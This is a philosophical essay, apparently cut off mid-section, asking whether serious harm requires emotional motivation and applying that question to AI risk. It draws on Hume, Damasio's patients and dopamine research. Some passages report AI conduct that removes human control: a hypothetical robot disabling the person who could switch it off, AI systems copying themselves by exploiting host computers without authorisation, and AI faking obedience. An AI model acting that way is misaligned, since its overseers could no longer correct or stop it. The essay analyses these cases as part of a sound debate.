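# Does serious harm require emotional motivation?

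## What is the claim that an agent without emotions is no threat?

People commonly assume that serious harm requires emotional motivation. Murders, wars and tyrannies seem to come from anger, hatred, envy and the desire to rule, so a person who felt none of these would have little reason to hurt anyone. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), some people find this reassuring. They argue that machines have no anger or ambition and so will not harm people unless told to, however intelligent they become.

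The claim that an agent without emotions is no threat depends on a more general claim, that serious harm requires emotional motivation. Most of the evidence on the general claim concerns people and animals, including poisoners, swindlers, soldiers and cats, rather than computers.

### The argument as its defenders give it

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made a short and much-discussed version of this claim in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and hold that it does not determine what the goal is. Natural selection gave animals their goals, building survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals gain social rank, so people expect intelligence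 and domination to go together. Because AI systems did not evolve this way, Zador and LeCun conclude, they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun support this with examples from animals. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, and they live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. The males fight for rank because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males fight. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. This is decent evidence that an intelligent species need not be domineering. But it leaves open whether an agent can do great damage without being domineering, and we would need to settle that too before concluding that an agent without emotions is no threat.

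The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case four years earlier. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) argues that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence. He attributes history's despots and serial killers to testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He finds it telling that the prophets of doom rarely imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to annihilate anyone. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", he writes. His later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* traces the mistake to a confusion of intelligence with motivation. In human brains, he argues, reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, and people wrongly assume that the two always go together.

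Pinker's 2015 essay assumed that AI progress would be very slow, with people making the changes at every stage. That assumption has aged badly, but his point about motives does not depend on the pace of progress. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, granted that the dangers of AI are real but warned that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Alexander was not satisfied, and in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) he called Pinker's public writing on the topic dishonorable. Pinker followed in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay on intelligence, consciousness and altruism, among other things.

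All of these writers think AI could do harm. Zador and LeCun expect people to turn it into weapons and expect it to disrupt the economy. Pinker can imagine a malevolent genius with a battalion of robots, though he thinks that chain of events is improbable. But they deny that an AI system would do such things of its own accord.

People who make this claim also have a second argument, which doesn't depend on whether the system has emotions. Suppose an AI system is told to hold the water behind a dam at a certain level, and it floods a town to do so. It needs no desire for dominance to do this, so its lack of emotions wouldn't make it safe. Pinker discusses this case and calls it self-refuting. He argues that designers brilliant enough to build such a machine would hardly give it control without testing it, and that a machine that clever would hardly misunderstand its instructions so badly.

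LeCun argued similarly in an online discussion of the 2019 article, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had given him the standard reply, instrumental convergence, which is the thesis that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Russell's example was a coffee-fetching robot that has "no built-in emotions" and still disables the person who might switch it off. LeCun replied that only fools would build such a machine without safeguards, just as only fools would build a car without brakes. He may be right, but this is an argument about the competence of engineers. When the danger comes from a goal, even the claim's defenders rely on something other than the absence of emotion for protection.

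### The quarrel over evolvable AI

Zador and LeCun assumed that AI systems have not gone through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, challenged that assumption in 2023. The biologist Richard Lewontin had given three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants do better than others, and offspring inherit the difference. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive market meet all three, and that selection will therefore favour the selfish and ruthless ones.

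In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. They argue that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders killed the aggressive ones or kept them from mating. Biologists usually call a species domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and AI systems pass that test, because GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. The two philosophers caution that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could breed AI systems for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems ever "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

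In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published a warning called *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It makes nearly the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. But the three are not much reassured by the comparison with livestock. Farmers select for traits that don't affect their control over the animals, while AI developers select for cognitive capacity. Selecting for that may erode control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

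Boudry disagreed in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which he wrote without Friederich. He points out that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs have become no harder to control. He argues that a desire for survival or dominance has to come from either a programmer or thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can act only on the board, and how hard a system is to control depends on what it can affect as well as on its goals.

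Boudry sent PNAS a condensed version of his case, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because testers see only how a complex system behaves and may miss a rare catastrophic failure. They also argue that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. AI systems have already copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers without authorisation. The three concede that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but they worry that it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario.

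In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry is not persuaded, and points out that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. He thinks present systems only appear to deceive, because a chatbot has no stake in whether its lie succeeds, unlike a moth with false eyes on its wings. The moth doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes do better when the trick works.

Neither side's argument relies much on emotion. The HUN-REN statement cites the rabies virus as an example of an organism that can manipulate and harm another without superior intelligence, and the virus presumably has no emotions. Boudry himself says that a virus can wreak havoc even though it may not "want" to kill anyone. His objection is about goals. He argues that the word covers both the stubborn drives of evolved creatures, which hold across situations and include an impulse to survive, and the narrow targets that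 people give to software, which include no notion of a self. He thinks today's AI has only the narrow targets.

That is a better argument than the one about missing emotions, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich put outside the scope of their paper. Boudry later wrote in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation fit together. In the paper, they also discuss AI systems that might fake obedience, and object that the reasoning is circular because a deceptive intention already seems to presuppose selfishness. This objection holds if agents deceive only for their own sake, but a secretary who lies to callers out of loyalty is not being selfish.

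### The premises

None of the defenders writes the argument out as a syllogism, and some of them would want to amend it. Put together from what they say, it runs roughly like this:

1. An agent does serious harm of its own accord only if it has a hostile or dominating motive.
2. Hostile and dominating motives come only from emotions that natural selection produced.
3. AI systems have no such emotions.
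4. So AI systems are no threat of their own accord.

The word "emotion" slightly stretches Zador and LeCun's article, which is about instincts and drives. Russell brought in emotions by describing a robot without any, and LeCun used the word in his answer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Critics can cite research on planned aggression, psychopathy, fraud and corporate harm against premise 1, and defenders can cite the long record of killing out of anger, hatred and moral conviction.

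Premise 2 depends on the word "only." If a process other than evolution could produce a motive to dominate, an AI system's lack of an evolutionary past would not show that it lacks that motive. Philosophers address part of this premise when they ask whether anything can move an agent without feeling, and theorists address the rest when they ask which goals lead to the pursuit of power. Evidence on premise 3 comes from research on how AI systems have misbehaved and what went on inside them at the time. This premise is less secure than it sounds, because developers train language models on human writing, which is full of rage and ambition, and Boudry grants that the models can mimic the behaviour of deceptive people. An imitation that functions like anger could do damage whether or not the system feels anything.

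Premise 1 carries the most weight. If it is false, the other two can both be true and nobody is any safer.

### What the words mean

*Affect* covers emotions, moods and feelings of pleasure or displeasure. An *emotion* is usually brief and about something, as when a man is angry at his neighbour or afraid of a dog. A *mood* lasts longer and may be about nothing in particular.

*Motivation* is whatever moves an agent to act and keeps it at the task. *Affective motivation* is motivation that consists of an emotion, mood or feeling. The definition of motivation should leave open whether there is any other kind, because that is part of the dispute.

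A *goal* is an outcome towards which an agent directs its behaviour, changing its methods when something blocks the way. Pinker defines purpose as the control of operations, guided by the discrepancy between the current state of the world and a goal state. This definition does not include feeling, and a thermostat just about meets it. Pinker's theory of mind therefore leaves room for an agent that pursues a goal without feeling anything, which makes it hard to cite him in support of the view that unfeeling agents do nothing.

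*Serious harm* means death, lasting injury, captivity or ruin, for one person or many, that results from what an agent does in pursuit of its goals. The harm may be the aim, a means or a side effect. For example, a landlord causes serious harm by leaving a faulty boiler in place to save money if the tenants die as a result. The definition excludes a death caused by a tile sliding off a roof, because a tile has no goals.

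### Three claims and a poisoner

The first premise has three versions, and people shift between them. The strongest, the *hostility claim*, is that serious harm requires anger, hatred, cruelty or a desire to dominate. The *feeling claim* is weaker and requires only that the agent have some feeling, such as greed, boredom, love or the fear of being poor. The *goal claim* is the weakest and requires only a state that directs the agent to an outcome, whether or not the agent feels it.

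Suppose a nephew who is in debt reads up on arsenic and poisons his aunt for her house. He has nothing against her. She was kind to him when he was a boy, he visits her on Sundays, and if she had signed the house over to him last spring, he would have been glad to see her live to a hundred.

If the story is true as told, the hostility claim is false, because a woman is dead even though nobody hated her or wished to rule her. The story doesn't refute the feeling claim, because the nephew lies awake over his debts and enjoys picturing himself in the garden, and he might well never have bought the arsenic without those feelings. It doesn't refute the goal claim either, since he plainly had a goal.

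A defender of the hostility claim can still question the story, because people can act calmly out of hatred. A man who has waited twenty years for revenge may measure out the dose with a steady hand. A counterexample therefore has to show that hostility was missing from the *motive*, not just that the killer planned carefully and stayed calm. The best test is to ask whether he would have killed anyone who stood between him and the house, and whether he would have stopped if he could have had the house some other way. For the nephew the answer to both is yes, so his aunt's death was only a means of getting the house. Real cases are harder to judge, because the evidence about motive often comes from the offender, who has reasons to lie, or from a psychologist's rating made years later.

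A single clear case of serious harm without emotional motivation is enough to refute the claim that serious harm requires it. One case doesn't show that such harm is common, so a defender can still make the weaker claim that it is rare. That would be worth knowing about people, but it is less clear how much it would tell us about machines, which need not have the same mix of motives.

No human case, however cold, can refute the feeling claim. As far as anybody knows, every conscious person always has some affect. Illness, injury and temperament can flatten particular emotions, sometimes drastically, but nobody can remove all of a person's emotions to see whether they still do harm. A defender of the claim can therefore always point to some slight desire or relief in a killer and say that it moved him. Human evidence can still weaken the claim. If people who feel less do as much harm as other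 people, or more, then the amount of feeling looks like a poor explanation of the harm.

A real counterexample would need an agent that feels nothing at all. A virus feels nothing but is hardly an agent, and a company is an agent of sorts but consists of people who have feelings. An AI system is the obvious candidate, though some people will always doubt that it lacks feelings. A defender of the claim could also say that a machine without feelings is never really *motivated*, so the harm it does is not really the work of an agent. One can use the word that way, but the town below the dam is still flooded, so the redefined claim doesn't show that people are safe from such a machine.

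The reassuring argument therefore depends on which of the three claims is true. If the hostility claim is false but the feeling claim is true, one can still argue that serious harm needs feeling, that AI feels nothing, and that AI is therefore no threat. If the feeling claim is also false, only the goal claim is left, and an AI system that pursues goals meets its condition. The goal claim is close to true by definition, given what "agent" means, and nobody in the debate has much reason to dispute it.

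### What emotion drives and what it restrains

Emotion can push people towards harm, which is its *driving role*. It also has a *restraining role*, because fear, guilt and pity hold people back.

Many people have debts and an elderly relative with a house, but hardly any of them kill for the inheritance. Some have no doubt worked out the odds of getting caught, but most never get that far, because they love the relative or because the thought of killing sickens them. Removing all feeling from an indebted nephew would remove the worry and daydreams that might lead him to kill, but also the love, disgust and dread of prison that hold him back. Whether he would then be safer depends on what remains. If nothing remains that moves him, he will do nothing, which is roughly how Boudry pictures a language model that nobody has asked a question. If some unfelt state still directs him to kill, he will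 have no feelings to stop him.

Emotions such as anger can motivate people to do harm, but emotions also restrain people from doing it. The claim that an agent without emotions is no threat is based only on the missing motivation. Such an agent would also lack the emotional restraint, which is why some writers compare AI systems with psychopaths.

Restraint does not have to be a feeling. It can also come from a rule or from a second goal that outweighs the first. Zador and LeCun mention the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being, and LeCun wanted "safeguard terms" in the machine's objective. He compares such safeguards to brakes. Somebody has to design and install them, and they have to work. In people, much of the restraint comes from evolution and upbringing, without anyone designing it. Evolution gave humans the capacity for pity as well as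 the urge to dominate, so anyone who argues that machines lack that urge because they didn't evolve should add that they lack pity for the same reason.

The claim that emotions motivate harm and the claim that they restrain it need separate evidence. The finding that guilt keeps people from cheating doesn't show whether people need a feeling to start cheating. Even if most assaults begin in anger, that is no reason to think a person without anger or pity would be gentle.

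### The cool scoundrel and the heat of passion

An old intuition holds the opposite, that the person without passion is the one to fear. Immanuel Kant gave its best-known statement in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he argues that only a good will is good without qualification. He says that moderation in the passions, self-control and calm reflection, which the ancients praised without reserve, can become thoroughly evil without the principles of a good will. A scoundrel's coolness ("cold blood" in Kant's German), he writes, makes him far more dangerous and also more abominable in other people's eyes.

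Kant's use of "dangerous" is easy to understand, because anger fades, is easy to notice, and makes people clumsy. Someone who stays cool can wait for the right moment and choose a poison whose effects a doctor will mistake for gastric fever.

Criminal law has long ranked killings in a similar way. In common-law countries, a person who kills in the heat of passion, after serious provocation and before having time to cool down, can be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. United States federal law still describes such a killing as one "upon a sudden quarrel or heat of passion". In 2009, Parliament replaced the defence of provocation in England and Wales with one called loss of control, which is expressly unavailable to anyone who acted in "a considered desire for revenge". Many American states reserve their most serious category of murder largely for premeditated killings. The German criminal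 code lists greed and treachery among the features that make a killing murder, and both would apply to the nephew.

Courts do not require hatred either. Murder in English law requires "malice aforethought", but the phrase lost its plain meaning long ago. An intention to kill or to cause really serious injury is enough, with or without ill will, so the nephew's fondness for his aunt would be no defence. Judges have evidently seen enough killers like him to find the hostility claim useless as a definition.

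The law is weaker evidence about danger than it first appears, though, because its ranking is mostly about blame. A provoked killer gets some allowance because an ordinary person might also have lost control, whereas the poisoner had weeks to reconsider. This fits Kant's second point, that cold blood makes the scoundrel more abominable, but gives little support to his first, that it makes him more dangerous. A legal system could treat cold killers more harshly even if hot-blooded ones killed ten times as many people.

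Kant's remark also concerns a *scoundrel*, a man who already has bad ends and whose coolness makes him better at achieving them. Pinker could accept all of this, since he too thinks a capacity is only as dangerous as the goal it serves. Kant does not explain in that passage where a cool agent gets its ends, or whether it could have acquired them without ever feeling anything.

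## Can anything be motivated without feeling?

Kant's scoundrel has bad ends from the start. Many philosophers have thought that an agent could not have ends of any kind if it never felt anything. They usually cite David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, though his views support theirs less than they suppose.

### Hume and the calm passions

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anybody to act. He says we use reason to work out how ideas relate to one another, as in arithmetic, and to discover what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn how much he owes, but the total affects what he does only because he wants to pay his debts. In the same way, a nephew who wants his aunt's house might learn how to kill her from a chapter on arsenic, but he wouldn't act on it if he didn't care about the house. Hume uses the word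 "passion" for whatever makes an outcome matter to a person.

Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions", and that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Pinker makes much the same point when he says that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If this is right, cleverness alone does no harm, but it also wouldn't lead an agent with a terrible goal to notice that the goal was terrible and drop it.

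Whether Hume supports the claim that motivation requires feeling depends on whether passions are feelings, and he thinks some passions are barely felt. He divides them into violent passions, such as what a man feels just after being insulted, and calm ones. His examples of calm passions are benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children. They "produce little emotion in the mind", he writes, and people know them more by their effects than by any sensation, which is why philosophers mistake them for reason. Calm passions can still be strong. A father who gets up at five for twenty years to provide for his children is acting on one, though on most mornings he probably feels little except tiredness.

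Resentment is an odd thing to find on that list. Its inclusion means that, for Hume, a settled wish to hurt somebody can guide a person for years with hardly any feeling. Hume comes close to allowing a passion that nobody feels, but he can't allow one, because he classes passions as impressions, which are things present to the mind.

### Wanting as a direction of fit

Modern Humeans still hold that action needs a desire as well as a belief, but most no longer require that the desire be felt. Law calls this view of motivation "pretty standard" in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, a paper that criticizes one of the main arguments for it, made by the philosopher Michael Smith.

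Smith starts from a metaphor that philosophers usually explain with Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a shopping list. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the man's list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. A belief is like the notes because it ought to fit the world, while a desire is like the list because the person tries to make the world fit it.

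Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, turned this into an account of what the two states do. Suppose a woman believes there is milk in the fridge. When she opens the door and sees none, the belief normally goes. If she *wants* there to be milk, the desire survives the sight of the empty shelf and disposes her to go out and buy some. Smith then argues in three steps:

1. To have a reason that motivates you is, among other things, to have a goal.
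2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. To be in such a state is to desire.

None of the steps involves feeling. Smith points out that a father who wants his children to do well may feel this desire now and then, but he doesn't stop wanting it in between. Smith also describes a man who goes out of his way each morning to buy his newspaper at a stand with mirrors behind the counter. He would indignantly deny that he goes there to look at himself, but if the owner took the mirrors down, he would start buying his paper somewhere nearer.

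The account has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Dennis Stampe's objection about a nervous tennis player. The player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and this belief disposes him to serve that way, though he doesn't want to. Some philosophers answer that a desire must have the function of bringing about its object, which the player's belief lacks. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) raise a different worry. Smith can rename desires "pro-attitudes" to include hopes and wishes, but if anything that gets a person to act counts as one, it becomes trivially true that action requires a desire. Other critics think that judging something to be good can move people without any prior desire. None of these objections implies that motivation requires feeling, and if the last is right, motivation requires even less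 than Smith claims.

Some philosophers do include feeling in their account of desire. On a pleasure-based theory, wanting something to be true means being disposed to be pleased when it seems true and displeased when it seems false. Galen Strawson defends this partly by imagining creatures that can feel but were never able to act, and that still seem to want things. That may show that wanting doesn't require action, but it doesn't show that action requires feeling. Carolyn Morillo came closer to showing this. She argued from neuroscience that episodes of pleasure are releases of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and that the same releases set off action. If she was right, pleasure is what moves people, even if Smith's definition allows for motivation without it.

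### Elliot and the four decks

The best-known scientific argument that people need emotion to act sensibly comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he recalls growing up with the advice that sound decisions come from a cool head. He changed his mind after studying patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that also affects some moral judgements.

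One of them was a businessman whom Damasio calls Elliot. Surgeons had removed a benign tumour from his brain. Time's *Glimpses of the Mind* describes him as still intelligent, with a wry sense of humour, but unable to keep appointments or make decisions without trouble. He squandered much of his savings on bad investments, and it didn't seem to bother him. In the laboratory he could think of plenty of sensible responses to a social problem, but then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

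Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, and the brain links the reaction to that kind of choice. The next time the option comes up, part of the reaction returns, perhaps as a sinking stomach, and steers the person away before they have weighed the pros and cons. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio calls these reactions "marker" signals and allows that some of them work without the person noticing.

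Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues designed a card game to test this, the Iowa gambling task. In the original version, as *The Prominent Deck B Phenomenon in Schizophrenia* describes it, players begin with a loan of $2,000 and make 100 choices from four decks, trying to win as much as they can. They see what they have won or lost after each card. Nobody tells them how the decks differ. The payoffs below follow *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

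| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | $250 lost |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | $250 lost |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | $250 won |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | $250 won |

Researchers usually score the game as the number of cards a player takes from C and D minus the number taken from A and B. Healthy players gradually come to prefer C and D. The patients still preferred A and B at the end of the game.

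In 1997 the Iowa group also measured how much players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and they started avoiding the bad decks before they could explain why. The patients showed no such reaction. Some patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that the healthy players had been acting on hunches. The Iowa group had asked open-ended questions about what players knew and felt, whereas Maia and McClelland asked players to rate each deck, give their reasons and estimate its average result. The players knew a good deal early on, and they reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it, so perhaps they just understood the game. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling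 Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the 2004 study included neither patients nor skin measurements. The reply is fair, because what healthy players know can't explain why a patient who knows the same thing keeps losing.

There is another explanation for the patients' performance, though. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* points out that the big loss in a bad deck can come late, so the deck looks good at first and players have to unlearn their first impression. Damage to this region makes such unlearning harder. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested the idea in 2005 by reordering the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. So the game is rather weak evidence for bodily markers in particular.

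Even if Damasio is right, Elliot doesn't support the claim that motivation requires feeling very well, because he never stopped pursuing things. He put his savings into one venture after another, and the card players kept drawing from the $100 decks. They all seem to have lost the dread that makes other people stop. Losing that emotional restraint made them reckless, though they mostly harmed themselves.

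### People who stop starting things

Other patients do stop acting on their own, usually after damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to select and start actions. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After several small strokes, he would sit opposite his neurologist in silence until someone asked him a question. When asked what he had been thinking about, he would say he had had no thoughts at all. A retired police officer with similar damage could go more than a day without asking for food. A young woman with carbon monoxide poisoning lay down under an umbrella on a beach and got badly sunburnt because she stayed where she was as the shade moved.

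Neither of the men was sad or anxious, and the professor's intellect was largely intact. Patients like these can often do things well if somebody tells them to. They seem to care about nothing and do nothing unprompted, as Hume's followers would predict, but it is unclear whether they have stopped feeling or still feel and have lost whatever turns a feeling into an action. Habib favours the second explanation. He thinks the damage cuts the link between emotion and action, and he allows that these patients may still experience emotion behind a blank face.

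Schmidt and colleagues tested something like this in *Disconnecting force from money* (2008). They compared 13 such patients with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were not on medication. In one task, the experimenters told people how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, people could win more money by squeezing harder, and the sum at stake varied. The two groups responded similarly to the instructions, and their skin reacted similarly to the money. But the patients with basal ganglia damage squeezed no harder for a large sum than for a small one.

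So their sweating changed with the size of the sum, but what they did with their hands did not. This suggests that they lacked drive more than the ability to evaluate the sums. However, sweating doesn't prove that they felt anything, and the comparison group also had a brain disease.

A man known as KD lost his drive after two strokes at 41. Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) report in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* that he lost his job, never got round to claiming unemployment benefit, and left his music system in its boxes because he "couldn't be bothered". He was not depressed. In one experiment, he had to look towards a target when a traffic light turned green. Faster responses earned more money and looking too soon brought a small fine, so it paid to gamble by starting to move just before the green. Healthy volunteers gambled on 42%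 of trials and KD on 8%. An hour after a dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, he began to gamble more, reaching 43% of trials by the end of the session. A longer course of a related drug also made him livelier and more sociable.

KD is only one man, but his case makes it hard to say that people like him have simply lost their feelings. The professor, by contrast, still got up, ate and did a little teaching, and he said he did these things "just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm". If we take him at his word, he was motivated, though weakly, with very little feeling.

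### Wanting without liking

Morillo's theory depended on dopamine being pleasure, as most neuroscientists in the 1980s thought it was. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, explain how they came to give up that idea. They needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal would work, so they used facial expressions. Human babies and rats both lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If dopamine produced the pleasure, blocking it should have stopped the licking.

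Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. Those rats never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord. But when someone put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips like any other rat. They could also learn to dislike the taste after it had made them ill. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without increasing how much they liked it.

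Robinson and Berridge call the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of getting it "liking". A rat's lip movements can't show that it feels pleasure, but people can describe what they feel, and the results in people are similar. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting one. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people want a reward, but not how much they like it. Robinson and Berridge use this difference to explain how repeated drug use can make the "wanting" system overreact for years, so that an addict craves a drug he no longer much enjoys.

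This counts against Morillo's argument and the idea that pleasure is what motivates people. It counts less against the feeling claim, because craving is itself a feeling, and often a miserable one.

In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge discuss, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for cocaine. On one day the cocaine dose was too low to feel, and it produced no pleasure, arousal or detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons were worthless and insisted that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In *How the brain translates money into force* (2007), Pessiglione and colleagues similarly found that people squeezed a handgrip harder for larger sums of money even when they couldn't report which sum was at stake.

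So people can pursue a reward without feeling any attraction to it that they can report. That is about the closest human evidence gets to motivation without affect, but it still falls short, because the cocaine users had plenty of other feelings that day. Pressing a button is also a small act compared with planning a murder. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes "wanting", an urge that cues trigger, from an ordinary desire with a goal that the person could state. The nephew's desire for the house is of the ordinary kind, so dopamine experiments are less relevant to it.

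### Vulcans

Nobody has found a person who has goals but no feelings, so philosophers have imagined one. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers describes "philosophical Vulcans", who are conscious and can see, think and act, but feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They differ from the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, who have emotions but have learned to control them. The closest real person he mentions is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness. But she has plenty of happy feelings, so she is not a philosophical Vulcan.

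Chalmers asks whether it would be wrong to kill a Vulcan, a being with no capacity for affect, and he thinks it plainly would be. To make the case, he has to argue that Vulcans could have goals. A Vulcan wouldn't eat good food for enjoyment, but it might judge that science is important, want to advance it, and do whatever it thought would help. Chalmers says that people already do many mundane things without any associated feeling. He also cites the separation of "wanting" from "liking", and asks why a being without affect couldn't still be motivated.

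That last step is the doubtful one. Each of a person's actions might be possible without a feeling, but a person who had never felt anything might never have come to care about science. Kant seems to have thought so. In a passage from his lectures that Chalmers quotes, he says that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know all objects without being moved by them, and that "everything would be the same to them".

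The philosopher Declan Smithies similarly holds that desire depends on affect. He uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has a brute disposition to turn on radios but doesn't want to hear the news or enjoy music. Smithies argues that Radioman has no good reason to turn them on and doesn't really desire to. Chalmers replies that Vulcans differ from Radioman because they judge their goals to be worthwhile.

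For a question about harm, it hardly matters which of them is right about Radioman, since he turns the radios on either way.

Luke Roelofs, also responding to Chalmers, suggests that moral status depends on having conscious states that motivate, whether or not they are pleasures and pains. This doesn't assume an answer to whether motivation needs affect. If it does, the proposal picks out the same beings as the older view that moral status requires affect, but if unemotional judgements can motivate too, the proposal also covers Vulcans. Because it concerns *conscious* motivation, it leaves open whether something without consciousness could pursue a goal.

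### Machines that don't give a damn

In 1979, the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence" is that computers "don't give a damn." He argued that to follow a story about a man who is ashamed of himself, a reader has to know what it is to have a self-image and care about it, so a machine with nothing at stake won't understand the story. Language models now follow such stories well, so either they care about something or the skill requires less caring than he supposed. In either case, his argument is about what it takes to understand people, and the machine that floods the town only has to pursue a goal.

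AI researchers disagree about whether a capable agent needs emotions, and much of the disagreement comes from using the word differently. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews both sides. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, doubted that a machine could be intelligent without any emotions. Damasio and his colleague Kingson Man want to build machines that monitor and regulate their own internal condition, as bodies do, and they suggest that such machines might be less of a threat if they could also sense how others feel. Critics cite AlphaGo, which plays Go without any emotional mechanism. They also worry that a machine with bad moods might attend to its moods instead of its work.

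Readers of LeCun's 2019 article with Zador might be surprised by his later design for autonomous machines. It includes a module that computes a "cost", roughly how bad the present state is, and a "critic" that learns to predict future costs. He thinks these would be the machine's emotions, and that autonomous agents will inevitably have something similar. That makes it hard to argue that such machines are safe because they lack emotions. But a number that steers behaviour needn't be a feeling, and Li and colleagues say that by artificial emotion they don't mean that the system feels anything in a human way. The iCub robot, for example, moves less and more cautiously as its battery runs down. Researchers call this "anxiety-like", but an engineer could describe it just as well without the word.

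AlphaGo comes close to meeting Smith's definition of wanting to win. When an opponent's move blocked one way of winning, it searched for another. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in four of five games in 2016.

Feeling and motivation are so entangled in people that the feeling claim may well be true of our species. But brain injuries show only what a human brain depends on, and because that brain evolved with feelings already in it, they can't show that every agent must work the same way. Even in people, the part of the system that drives behavior seems to be separable from pleasure and sometimes from anything the person notices. Building a machine with only that part is not obviously impossible. The cases of Elliot and KD don't show what such a machine would pursue, because both men had acquired their goals over decades of ordinary feeling before they were injured.

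## Is planned aggression free of emotion?

Elliot lost his savings and KD lost his job, but neither attacked anyone. Planned violence is a better place to start looking for violence without emotion. People have long contrasted it with violence committed in anger, and some of the best evidence that the two differ comes from cats.

### Two ways for a cat to attack a rat

In 1962, Marvin Wasman and John Flynn published experiments on cats that normally left rats alone. They implanted electrodes in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and switched on a current while a rat was nearby. The cats attacked in two quite different ways, depending on where the electrode was.

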